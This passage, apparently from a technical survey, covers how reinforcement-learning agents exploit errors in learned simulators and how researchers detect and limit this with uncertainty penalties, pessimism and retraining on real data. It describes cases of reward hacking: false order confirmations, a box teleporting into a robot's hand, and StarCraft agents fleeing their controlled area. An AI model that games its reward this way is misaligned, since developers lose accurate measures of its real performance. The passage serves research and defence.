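Another option is to replace the judge with a measure of similarity. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a method that converts the predicted and real observations into numerical representations of their meaning and rewards the simulator for bringing them closer together. In the paper's tests, this was less open to reward hacking than a judge. However, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* notes that a predicted shop page can be close to the real one in wording and meaning but omit the one product the agent needs. A simulator could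 earn a high reward for that page even though the agent couldn't use it to complete its task.

### When the boundary breaks down

In another Detective rollout, the agent entered "go west". The simulator described a closet with a small black pistol in it, then also wrote the agent's next answer, "take small black pistol", including the tag that marks an answer. No score rose, so this is a fault an agent might exploit rather than a case of exploitation. It still damages the rest of the rollout, because every later decision follows a history that contains a choice the agent never made. Software can prevent this by cutting off the simulator's output at the tag.

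At every step, the VizDoom agent's policy received the compressed frame and the memory of the recurrent network that simulated the game. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to letting a player read the game engine's internal memory, and they argue that this access helped the agent find ways to manipulate the simulator. A web agent that receives only the text of a page lacks this information, but it may still learn which actions tend to produce a favourable reply.

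Agents trained in StarCraft II, a strategy game that runs on ordinary code, exploited a flaw in the training software, which controlled their units only within a certain area. Dharna and colleagues quote the researcher Jakob Foerster, whose team saw rewards rising and assumed that the agents were learning to fight. The agents had learned to run out of the area, where the game's own, fairly competent computer player took over their units. The team discovered this only by watching the agents play.

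### Telling exploitation from poor transfer

A low score in the real environment doesn't by itself show that an agent exploited its simulator. The clearest evidence comes from testing saved versions of the policy, $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$, in both environments during training and following the gap

$$g_k = \hat J(\pi_k) - J(\pi_k).$$

In exploitation, the simulated return rises while the real return stalls or falls, so the gap grows. Other patterns suggest other problems:

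| Simulated return | Real return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises, but by less | Partial transfer |
| Rises | Stalls or falls | Exploitation, or skills too specific to the simulator |
| High from the start | Low throughout | The simulator is too easy |
| Flat | Falls | Training on misleading responses |

*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* gives an example of partial transfer, in which an agent improved at real tasks by training on imperfect predictions. The paper's agents write machine learning code for competitions, and a language model predicts the score without running the code. One agent with 9 billion parameters trained only on predicted scores. Its real results on unseen tasks rose from the 9.6th percentile of the competition leaderboards to the 16.1st, compared with the 18.8th after training with real runs.

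Simulated users can be too cooperative, which inflates agents' scores even if the agents haven't learned to exploit it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports that this was true of GPT-4o, and that agents' success dropped sharply when a model trained on 384,000 real conversations replaced it as the simulated user. The runner and walker policies that got worse with further training in Ariq and Ahmad's fixed simulator fit the last row of the table.

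The second row needs more investigation, because an agent can score badly in reality without having benefited from any particular error in the simulator. It might have become good at the page layouts its simulator tends to generate, which are plausible but differ from those of the real site. To check whether an error is responsible, a developer can find the step that earns the reward and repeat it in a resettable copy of the real environment. The developer can also correct the suspected error and run the same policy in the simulator again. If simulated success falls from 90% to 45% once the shop stops confirming unpaid orders, half of the apparent success came from that error.

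A system can also compare the two scores throughout training. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, about 10% of the groups of attempts receive both a predicted score and a real one, and the system tracks the squared difference between them after a correction. The squared difference grows as the predictions get worse, whether they are too high or too low. To detect exploitation, a developer would also need the average of the predicted score minus the real one, taken before the correction, which would rise if the simulator increasingly overrated the agent.

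Comparing training and test scores would not have revealed the exploit in the StarCraft case, because the agents trained and played in the same game. If the test environment has the same flaw, someone has to look at what the agent does.

### How often it happens

These reports show that exploitation and the errors that allow it occur, but not how often. Ha and Schmidhuber write only that the monsters did not shoot in "some rollouts", and Gou and colleagues state that their examples do not estimate how frequent such errors are. Published cases are also a biased sample. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 anecdotes because the behaviour was surprising, which makes exploitation look more common than it is. Two other biases make it look rarer. Sixteen of the 26 anecdotes had not been documented before, which suggests that many other cases are never published, and an exploit that looks like ordinary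 success may go unnoticed.

To estimate how often agents exploit a simulator, a developer would need to take a random sample of rollouts that succeeded in it and check each one against the real environment. If the developer checks $n$ rollouts and finds no exploit, the true share could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, or about 3% for 100 rollouts.

Even a careful estimate of an exploit's rate applies only to the policy that produced the sample. If an exploit occurs in 1% of rollouts, it appears in about one in thirteen groups of eight, and GRPO can reinforce it each time. A rate measured early in training may therefore be much too low by the end.

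## Trials of uncertainty penalties and pessimism

A developer can also try to prevent exploitation during training by lowering the agent's reward wherever the simulator may be wrong. Researchers developed this method, called pessimism, for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try new behaviour in the real environment. DynaWeb's agents trained under much the same restriction.

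### A penalty on each step

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the predicted reward for each simulated step with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

Here $u$ estimates how wrong the simulator may be about the result of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose policy A succeeds in 80% of simulated attempts, with a total uncertainty of 0.05 per attempt, and policy B succeeds in 95%, with an uncertainty of 0.40. A scores higher when $\lambda$ is 0.5 (0.775 to 0.75), but B scores higher when $\lambda$ is 0.2 (0.87 to 0.79). The order changes at about 0.43, and the simulated scores alone are no basis for choosing a $\lambda$ above or below that.

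### Why the penalised return can be a lower bound

Theory does give a value for $\lambda$, provided that $u$ is a true upper limit on the simulator's error. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the real return that policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$. Now imagine an attempt that takes its first $k$ steps in the simulator and the rest in the real environment. With $k = 0$, its expected return is the real return $J(\pi)$. As $k$ grows, it approaches the simulated return $\hat J(\pi)$. Each increase in $k$ replaces one real transition with a simulated one, which changes the expected value of the next state by

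$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat P}[V^\pi(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}[V^\pi(s')].$$

Adding up these changes over a simulated rollout gives

$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \gamma\, \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t G(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ is the average over rollouts in the simulator. If $\lambda u$ is at least $\gamma |G|$ at every step, it follows that

$$J(\pi) \ge \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda u(s_t,a_t)\big)\right].$$

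The right-hand side is the penalised return, so the policy's return in the real environment is at least that high. This bound counts only errors at steps the policy takes, whereas the simulation lemma uses the worst error anywhere. It assumes the reward function is correct, but Yu and colleagues note that a predicted reward can be treated as part of the next state.

Nobody knows $V^\pi$, but $|G|$ can't exceed the range of $V^\pi$ times the total variation between the real and simulated outcomes. That range is at most 1 for an undiscounted task whose only reward is 1 for success. Setting $\lambda = 1$ is then enough if $u$ is never smaller than the total variation. If the uncertainties in the example meet this condition, A succeeds at least 75% of the time in the real environment and B at least 55%. The scores calculated with $\lambda = 0.5$ could still be higher than the real success rates.

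Yu and colleagues also prove that the policy with the best penalised return falls short of any other policy by at most twice the other policy's total penalty. A simulator should be fairly accurate about behaviour similar to the recordings it learned from, so the penalty for such behaviour should be small. The trained policy should therefore do about as well as whoever produced the recordings, or better.

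They could not compute a true upper limit for a neural network, so their working version uses an estimator that, they write, "lacks theoretical guarantees". They trained several networks, each of which predicts the next state and the amount of random noise around it, and used the largest predicted noise as $u$. They leave $\lambda$ for the developer to choose. The NeurIPS summary of the paper's reviews, *MOPO* (2020), also describes the bound as loose.

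Noise also differs from ignorance, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out when explaining such penalties. If a shop's payments fail at random 5% of the time, a simulator might predict that rate perfectly, but each payment's outcome would still be noisy. A penalty on noise would discourage the agent from paying. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that Yu and colleagues tried only the noise estimate and that later researchers added measures based on disagreement between the networks.

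### Ending the rollout in unfamiliar territory

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, used disagreement from the start. They trained four networks on the same recordings, with different starting weights, and measured the largest distance between any two of their predictions:

$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j} \lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \rVert.$$

If the networks' disagreement exceeds a threshold, the simulator moves the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can't leave and where the reward is very low. Below the threshold there is no penalty. In a simulated shop, a click would open the next page as usual if the recordings covered it well, but would end the attempt if the networks disagreed too much about the result.

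MOPO's gradual penalty lets an agent take a few uncertain steps if they lead to a good outcome, whereas MOReL rules them out. However, a huge predicted reward can outweigh MOPO's penalty, while MOReL's HALT state ends the rollout whatever the predicted reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a milder version of HALT, which ends the rollout without a large negative reward. In a web task with a single reward at the end, an interrupted attempt would then count as an ordinary failure.

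### Training against an unfavourable simulator

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, avoided estimating uncertainty, which they consider unreliable for neural networks. Their method alternates between two kinds of update. One improves the policy in the current simulator, and the other changes the simulator to make the policy do worse, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \lambda V_\phi^\pi - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \hat P_\phi(s', r \mid s, a)\right].$$

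The first term is the policy's value in the simulator, and the second rewards accurate prediction of the recordings $\mathcal{D}$. If the recordings contain many payments, the simulator must still predict payments correctly. But it can predict that a button nobody pressed in the recordings leads to failure without becoming less accurate on them, so the policy learns to avoid that button.

The policy also becomes cautious gradually, because the simulator starts out as an ordinary one and becomes less favourable during training. In a small test problem, Rigter and colleagues found that their policies got stuck in poor solutions less often than those of a method that lowers its value estimates directly.

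### Results on simulated bodies

All three groups tested their methods on D4RL, a collection of recordings of simulated bodies such as a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The recordings come from policies of different quality. A score of 0 matches random movement and 100 matches an expert.

In tests by Yu and colleagues, the penalty improved scores on 11 of 12 sets of recordings and raised the average from about 24 to 37. The exception was the set of partly expert recordings of the hopper, where MOPO scored 23.7, the same method without a penalty scored 56.0, and imitating the recordings scored 111.9. Later papers list scores of 3.3 and 81.6 for MOPO on a newer version of that set, so the result seems to depend heavily on details of the set-up.

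Agents trained with pessimism could still go beyond the recorded behaviour. Yu and colleagues trained agents on recordings of a simulated cheetah running, but rewarded them for jumping as they ran. The best recorded attempt scored 1,809 under the new reward. An agent trained without a penalty scored 2,971, and one trained with MOPO scored 4,017.

Kidambi and colleagues reported an average score of 64.4 on D4RL and tracked the policy's real return during training. Without pessimism, the real return often fell after a few hundred updates, as expected when a policy exploits the simulator. With MOReL, it rose almost steadily, and the return in the pessimistic simulator never exceeded it by much, so there was no growing gap to indicate exploitation.

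In Rigter and colleagues' comparison, the average score was 68.9 with the unfavourable simulator and 57.9 with an ordinary one. But they tried three settings on each set of recordings and reported the one that did best in the real environment. When they chose the setting from the training data alone, the average was 65.5. They note that tuning in the real environment is common for such methods, although a developer who can't test there would have to do without it.

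The methods did much worse on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot gets a single reward for reaching its goal. This reward makes AntMaze more like a web task than the running tasks are. MOPO and MOReL scored zero on all six sets of recordings. RAMBO averaged 11, compared with 63 for the best method without a simulator. Rigter and colleagues mention a possible explanation from earlier work, that agents trained in a simulator move too aggressively and hit the walls.

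### Poor estimates and excess caution

An uncertainty estimate can be too high or too low. If it is too low, the agent can still exploit the simulator's error, and training steers the agent towards steps that combine a high reward with a wrongly low penalty. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several estimates with the simulator's true errors and found that their accuracy varied considerably, though some tracked the errors surprisingly well. Much longer rollouts than usual, combined with larger penalties, also worked better in its tests.

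If the uncertainty estimate is too high, the agent avoids steps that the simulator predicts correctly. For example, an agent can't learn a route through a checkout page if the simulator ends every attempt there. Kidambi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can flag an accurate prediction as unknown because it can't guarantee that the prediction is accurate. The loss in performance depends on the recordings used for training. Their simulated hopper scored 2,354 points when trained on recordings of random movement and 3,642 when trained on recordings of a partly trained policy.

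### The edge-of-reach problem

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, questioned whether the penalties work for the reason their inventors gave. They replaced the learned simulator with the exact physics of the test environment and left everything else unchanged. An exact simulator has no uncertainty, so the penalty disappears. If simulator errors were the only problem, the agents should have improved:

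| Recordings | Penalty method, learned simulator | Penalty method, exact simulator | RAVL, learned simulator | RAVL, exact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, medium quality | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Walker, medium quality | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Hopper, partly expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |

The collapse comes from cutting rollouts short. These agents learn a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action by repeatedly applying

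$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action the policy would take there. Suppose every rollout starts from a recorded state and lasts five steps. Some states can be reached only on the fifth step. The agent never acts from them, so no update ever corrects their values, yet the values of earlier states depend on them. If one of these values happens to be too high, the policy heads for that state and the error spreads backward.

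Sims and colleagues confirmed this in a simple two-dimensional environment, where correcting the values of 0.4% of the states solved the problem. On the benchmark, the agents' value estimates exploded, but their rewards in the learned simulator stayed below 10 and were no larger than the real ones. For false rewards to explain the exploding estimates, they would have had to be around a hundred million. The old penalties probably helped by accident, since uncertainty tends to be high far from the recordings, where these unreachable states also lie.

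The researchers' own method, RAVL, trains several value estimates and uses the lowest, so it stays cautious even when the simulator is exact. The learned simulators for this benchmark are very accurate, and the researchers suggest combining RAVL with an uncertainty penalty where errors are larger.

A web simulator makes far larger errors than a physics model of a hopper, so the benchmark may be a poor guide to how much a penalty would help in a web simulator. GRPO also can't fail in quite this way, because it scores whole attempts and doesn't learn values for individual states. PPO might fail this way if developers cut rollouts short and use its value network to estimate the remaining reward.

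### Uncertainty about a page

The networks in MOPO and MOReL predict short lists of numbers, such as joint angles, and the distance between two lists is easy to interpret. The NeurIPS reviewers noted that MOPO needs an explicit formula for the probabilities of the next state. A language model gives a probability for any text, but the agent's success depends on what the page means for the task, and many texts can have the same meaning.

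Token probabilities are the uncertainty measure that takes the least compute. If a simulator gives "Order placed" and "Thank you for your order" a 50% chance each, the uncertainty is one bit, even though both phrases report the same event. If it predicts a false confirmation with 99% probability, the uncertainty is only about 0.08 bits. An uncertainty penalty would therefore penalise the harmless choice of words and barely penalise the exploit. Averaging uncertainty over a page also hides a doubtful digit among thousands of predictable tokens, while summing it penalises long pages.

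Another option is to generate the page several times and compare only the facts that matter. If seven pages out of ten request payment and three confirm the order, $u$ could be 0.3. This handles differences in wording, but a developer has to decide which facts to compare, and ten samples per step would turn 120,000 simulated page loads into 1.2 million. Repeated samples also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, such as showing a completed order after a click on "Add to Cart".

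Different models are more likely to disagree about such a mistake. In EnvSimBench, four of the seven models rejected valid wildlife sightings. Comparing the models' answers would have marked that step as uncertain, but a majority vote would have picked the wrong answer. Separate models can still share errors, and fine-tuned copies of one model will probably share more of them, though they are cheaper to train.

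A judge could also estimate the chance that a real site would respond as the simulator did. To test the estimates, a developer would check whether, for example, about 80% of the responses given 80% confidence match the real environment. Like other tests on recorded actions, this test wouldn't cover actions the policy learns later.

### What a penalty would do in GRPO

In a method that compares attempts, a penalty based on a good uncertainty estimate can still be too small to discourage an exploit. In the earlier group of four attempts to order a lamp, one attempt paid, one got a false confirmation, and two failed. Suppose the false confirmation has an uncertainty of 0.6 and the other attempts have 0.1 each. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalised rewards are 0.9, 0.4, −0.1 and −0.1, and the false confirmation still gets an advantage of +0.3. That advantage becomes negative only when $\lambda$ exceeds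 about 1.33.

The penalty causes a different problem when all four attempts in a group fail. The agent would learn nothing from such a group without the penalty, but if the attempts have uncertainties of 0.10, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.11, adding the penalty and dividing by the standard deviation turns these tiny differences into advantages of +1 and −1. The agent would then learn to stay on familiar pages whether or not that helps with the task. A developer could avoid this by applying the penalty only to successful attempts or by not dividing by the standard deviation.

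### Attempts with language and video models

A brief literature search found no language-agent system that subtracts an explicit penalty for its simulator's uncertainty. The closest was *SELAUR* (2026), which notes that few researchers have used uncertainty in training language-model agents. It adjusts the rewards for single steps and whole attempts according to the probabilities of the agent's own tokens. This measures the agent's uncertainty about what to do, which may be very low in an agent that has learned to exploit a false confirmation.

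*PlanU* (2025) describes a search method for language-model agents that treats uncertainty in the opposite way, using a curiosity score to help choose which branches to explore. Curiosity is useful when the agent can find out what really happens, as Sutton's learner could when it looked for a shortcut in the maze. In a fixed simulator, curiosity could lead the agent to the simulator's mistakes.

WMRL, a system for agents that do machine learning research, adjusts a language model's predicted rewards without a penalty. According to *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), it rescales the predictions to fit real results at every training step, using a mapping that never reverses the order of two predictions. This can correct scores that are too high overall. But if the simulator scores policy B above policy A when A is actually better, applying the same mapping to both can't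 correct the order, whereas a penalty can.

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses an explicit uncertainty penalty in robotics, combining MOPO's formula with PPO and applying it to real robots. The result shows that the approach still works outside the old benchmarks. However, the simulator predicts a robot's movements, so the result does not show how to measure uncertainty in a web page.

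Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, present what they believe is the first method for estimating the uncertainty of video models. It needs no access to a model's internals, and it separates uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge, which a useful penalty would also have to do.

*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) trains a video model to estimate its confidence in each small part of a frame. On large collections of robot recordings, the estimates matched the model's actual accuracy and helped to detect unfamiliar situations. On a computer screen, these estimates could flag a single digit that may be wrong. The abstract does not mention training a policy with a penalty based on the estimates.

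### Repairing uncertain regions instead of avoiding them

Bhamidipaty and colleagues argue in *RENEW* that pessimism reduces the generalisation that makes simulators attractive. They use disagreement between networks to decide which predictions to correct. Their system generates pairs of short rollouts, mostly from states where the networks disagree, and collects judgements of which is more realistic. Training then makes the preferred rollout more probable in the simulator.

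The question has to be which attempt is more realistic. A person asked which attempt is better might choose the one that reaches the goal quickly by passing through a wall, and that answer would reinforce the error.

In five-by-five mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 83.8% to 96.5%. The same number from randomly chosen states raised it to 89.7%. A program with access to the true transitions made the comparisons, so these results don't include human mistakes. In some environments, learning a simulator from scratch this way took about a million comparisons to match learning from 1,000 recorded transitions. People would probably notice if a simulated shop skipped payment, but they couldn't tell from a page whether an item is really in stock.

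## Trials of correcting simulators with real data

Pessimism steers an agent away from places where its simulator may be wrong, but the errors stay in the simulator. Real data can correct them or limit the harm they do. Researchers have tried four ways of using it:

- Branching: each imagined rollout starts from a recorded real state and lasts only a few steps.
- Mixing: the agent trains on real trajectories alongside imagined ones.
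- Retrieval: the simulator looks up real records or instructions before it makes a prediction.
- Retraining: the agent acts in the real environment, and the simulator trains on what happened.

### Short rollouts from real states

The classic example of branching is MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, tested on simulated bodies such as a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". A physics program played the part of the real environment. The method repeats four steps:

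1. The current policy acts in the real environment, and the system records the results.
2. Several networks learn to predict the next state and reward from all the recordings.
3. The system picks recorded states at random, and the current policy continues from each one for $k$ steps in the learned simulator.
4. The policy trains on these imagined steps, with 20 to 40 updates for every real step.

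On a shopping site, a rollout could start from a recorded checkout page, so the agent could practise paying without the simulator first generating the ten pages before it. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the recordings in this method determine where the simulator is accurate and also supply the states where rollouts begin.

Short rollouts give simulator errors little time to build up, but they have a drawback. Their starting states come from older policies, and the current policy might never reach them. Janner and colleagues derived a limit on how far the real return can fall below the return estimated from branched rollouts. It simplifies to

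$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\,\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest total variation between the action probabilities of the current policy and those of the policy that collected the data, and $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the simulator's average error per step in situations that the current policy reaches. Longer rollouts shrink the first term and increase the second. Adding a step after the $k$th improves the guarantee only if $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ is larger than $\epsilon_{m'}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon_\pi = 0.10$ and $\epsilon_{m'} = 0.09$, the best length is 11 steps. If $\epsilon_{m'}$ is 0.10 or more, the best length is zero, which means the guarantee is strongest without the simulator.

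Developers usually know the simulator's error only on older recordings. An earlier version of the bound assumes the worst about how much that error grows as the policy changes, and under that assumption the best rollout length is always zero steps. Janner and colleagues therefore measured the growth by training a simulator on one policy's recordings and testing it on policies that differed more and more from that one. The error grew more slowly when the simulator had more recordings to learn from, which gave them a reason to use short rollouts.

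On the ant task, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC, the learning algorithm it uses, did after 3 million without a simulator. On the hopper task, lengthening simulated rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training worked best, though one-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the simulator was too inaccurate for the policy to learn effectively. The researchers also checked whether policies exploited the simulator's errors. A trained hopper policy's simulated and real returns agreed closely, and across the tasks the simulator tended to underestimate the real return.

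These results did not hold in every test. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) reports that MBPO, with the settings that had worked before, failed to improve the policy in six of 15 tasks from another collection, DeepMind Control. MBPO without the imagined data is the same as SAC, so the paper attributes the failures to that data.

*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that extremely short rollouts can produce a short-sighted policy, which chooses actions for their immediate reward. MBPO reduces this risk with networks that estimate later rewards. GRPO has no such network, and a one-step rollout would usually contain no reward in a web task that gives its only reward at the end.

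For language agents, the evidence on branching is less favourable. Gou and colleagues ran text-adventure experiments in which each branch started from a recorded point in a game. Students averaged 49.8 across five games when a branch contained one decision and no simulated reply, and 40.1 when it contained two decisions with a simulated reply between them. The untrained model averaged 22.1. The students trained without simulated replies did better in four of the five games. This fits what the bound implies for a poor simulator, but the simulator here was a prompted language model, and a specialised one might have helped.

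### Real trajectories in the training mix

Mixing real trajectories with simulated ones makes the agent less dependent on the simulator but doesn't correct the simulator. DynaWeb's agents benefited when about 40% of the trajectories were real, but those real trajectories were all successes. Suppose a group of four attempts to buy a lamp contains a real success, a correctly simulated success, a false order confirmation and a failure. GRPO gives the false confirmation the same advantage as the real success, +0.58.

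Real failures could counteract the exploit directly. If the fourth attempt were a real one in which the agent clicked "Add to Cart", stopped and earned nothing, it would get an advantage of −1.73, outweighing the +0.58 for the same behaviour in the simulator. Recording such a failure requires running the exploiting agent on a real site or a copy of one.

### Retrieving instructions

DreamGym retrieves recorded transitions for its simulator, whereas *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) retrieves tutorials and uses its simulator only for lookahead. It searches for tutorials on the task and puts the best matches in the simulator's prompt. The simulator then predicts a few steps for each candidate action, a language model compares and ranks the predicted outcomes, and the agent takes the top-ranked action. In one task, the agent had to copy a screenshot to the cursor's position in a document.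 It lost the cursor's position and got stuck without a tutorial, but used the "Insert Image" command when it had one.

Without tutorials, three language models picked the true next page out of two in 77% to 86% of cases, but only 50% to 65% of their plans for whole tasks matched the documented procedure. Retrieving tutorials raised the share of matching plans to between 85% and 95%, although this comparison favours retrieval because the documented procedures also came from tutorials.

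On 87 OSWorld tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 38.5% of the time with R-WoM, 31.2% with WebDreamer's lookahead and 27.8% with tutorials but no simulator. On 113 WebArena tasks the rates were closer, at 34.6%, 31.9% and 32.8% respectively. R-WoM performed best when looking about three steps ahead, while WebDreamer's performance declined beyond two.

A later experiment suggests that most of this gain came from the tutorials. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, added a comparison that the R-WoM experiments lacked, in which both the agent and the judge that chooses among its candidate actions read a tutorial but see no predictions. They also tested perfect predictions, by trying each candidate action in a virtual machine, saving the real screenshots and restoring the machine. With Qwen3-VL-32B on 360 OSWorld tasks, the results were:

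| Information for the agent and judge | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No tutorial and no predictions | 47.4% |
| Tutorial | 57.4% |
| Tutorial and predicted text, one to three steps ahead | 51.5–54.0% |
| Tutorial and real future screenshots, one to three steps ahead | 57.5–58.0% |

Real screenshots added less than one percentage point, even though they contain no simulation error. Nguyen and colleagues found that the main obstacle was the judge's failure to recognise progress and completed tasks. A more faithful simulator would not fix that. This result applies to lookahead, where the agent can do without predictions. An agent trained in a simulator experiences only predicted pages, so their accuracy may matter much more in training.

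### Improving the agent and simulator in turn

In *WebEvolver*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retrained the simulator on their agent's browsing. The agent, based on Llama-3.3-70B, attempted 1,516 tasks on live websites. The same base model judged the attempts, and the successful ones were used to train both the agent and the simulator. The improved agent then attempted the tasks again to produce data for a second round of training.

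Without simulated data, the agent's success rate on 473 WebVoyager tasks rose from 33.0% to 38.7% after one round and was still 38.7% after three. Fang and colleagues then had the agent attempt the training tasks it had failed in the simulator, for up to seven steps each. An agent trained on the successful simulated attempts together with real ones reached 42.5%. That is about 18 more tasks than after the third round, a gain not much larger than its standard error, and success on GitHub fell from 43.9% to 26.8%. Using the simulator to look two steps ahead, with GPT-4o scoring the outcomes, raised the overall rate to 51.4%.

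Retraining improved the simulator too. GPT-4o's overall rating of its pages was 38.8 out of 100 before training, 43.2 after one round and 51.8 after two. Most of the second round's improvement was in the first predicted step:

| Simulator | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 50.5 | 46.6 | 46.3 | 37.7 |
| After two rounds | 72.9 | 52.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

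Fang and colleagues argue that invented pages pose little risk, because the agent needs to learn flexible behaviour and not exact page contents. This is reasonable for an invented headline but not for a false order confirmation. Their procedure was unlikely to correct such an error. The simulator learned only from attempts that a judge had accepted, so its training data contained few failures. In the reported experiment, after training on imagined attempts, the agent also did not return to the live sites to collect data for another simulator, so any false shortcut it had learned would have gone uncorrected.

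*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) lists newer systems that improve the agent and simulator together, including some with video simulators. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* cautions that training the two together may be unstable, and that there is little evidence for text simulators outside web tasks.

### The box that jumped into a robot's hand

The clearest example of repairing an exploited simulator comes from robotics. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. They first recorded 16.5 hours of unstructured activity on the real robot, then used the recordings to train a 1.4-billion-parameter video simulator to predict the robot's camera view after each command. They also used frames labelled by people to train a second network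 to give rewards. They then trained the robot's policy entirely in the simulator, without demonstrations to imitate.

It exploited the simulator in at least two ways. In one rollout, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it, as if pulled by an "invisible force". Both rollouts produced frames that earned a high reward.

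Amigo and colleagues then ran the exploiting policies on the real robot. A real box doesn't jump into a hand, so the recordings captured what happens after those movements outside the simulator. The researchers fine-tuned the simulator for 3,000 updates on the original and new recordings together, and trained a new reward network. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of data, about a fifth of the final 20.9 hours. In their before-and-after examples, the box no longer moves by itself in the corrected simulator.

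The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 of 10 for a policy that imitated demonstrations. This shows that a policy trained in the repaired simulator can work on the real robot. It doesn't show how much the repair contributed, because Amigo and colleagues report no success rate on the real robot for policies from the unrepaired simulator. They also did not compare the 4.4 hours of targeted data with another 4.4 hours of unstructured activity.

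### Why the current policy's data is worth more

There is still good reason to expect targeted data to be more useful. Suppose people stop right after clicking "Add to Cart" in one recorded step out of 1,000. Another 10,000 steps recorded from people would contain about 10 examples of what the shop shows next. An agent that has learned to exploit a false confirmation might stop there in every five-step attempt, so 10,000 of its steps would contain 2,000 examples. Training the simulator on policies' own behaviour in the real environment also reduces $\epsilon_{m'}$, the error that limits rollout length in Janner and colleagues' bound.

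This data mainly corrects errors where the simulator predicts better results than the agent would really get. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a useful button does nothing, the agent learns not to press it, so its real attempts never reveal the mistake. Sutton's learner missed the new shortcut in its maze for the same reason. Correcting such mistakes would require some exploration, or recordings from people or other agents.

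To collect the data, the developer has to run a policy they already suspect of misbehaving. Some failures do little harm, such as a robot closing its hand on air or an agent filling a shopping cart and leaving. But if a simulator wrongly showed that deleting an account leads to a refund, testing the exploit on a live site could delete a real account. The developer would need a resettable copy of the site, or would have to stop the agent before the irreversible step and lose the most informative observation.

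Collecting real data takes longer in slow environments. At 10 commands per second, 4.4 hours of robot data contains about 158,000 commands. The same number of web actions, at ten seconds each, would take about 18 days on one browser. A website simulator might need far fewer actions, since successive robot frames are nearly identical.

None of these studies shows how much real data is needed to correct a simulator, because none tested the same correction with different amounts. Agents can sometimes learn usefully from very little real data. When Gou and colleagues repeatedly collected four new attempts per text adventure and trained the agent on what it had learned from them, its average score on six games rose from 7.1 to 47.0 after 20 attempts per game. They used no simulator, so the result doesn't show how many attempts would be needed to correct one.

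### Repair by comparing rollouts

Where new real actions are too dangerous or slow, people may still be able to recognise a false prediction. RENEW, the method by Bhamidipaty and colleagues that concentrates on uncertain predictions, asks which of two simulated rollouts is more realistic. It treats the simulator's own probabilities as a prediction of the answer:

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_\theta(\sigma^0) - \ell_\theta(\sigma^1))}},$$

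where $\ell_\theta(\sigma)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the simulator gives to rollout $\sigma$. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.2 to a player stopping at a wall and 0.6 to the player passing through. The formula then predicts a 25% chance that a person will prefer the stop. If the person does, training moves probability from passing through to stopping.

Choosing comparisons by uncertainty also helped preserve the simulator's correct predictions. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game, 100,000 comparisons from randomly chosen states increased its prediction error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW reduced it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that random comparisons overwrite correct predictions. RENEW's advantage was smaller in large (20-by-20) mazes, where 1,600 comparisons raised accuracy from 87.9% to 94.9% with RENEW and to 93.2% with random selection.

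These experiments measured prediction errors and uncertainty. They did not test whether a new policy trained in the repaired simulator would find another exploit. RENEW also relies on disagreement between networks to find errors, so it could miss a false confirmation that every network predicts.

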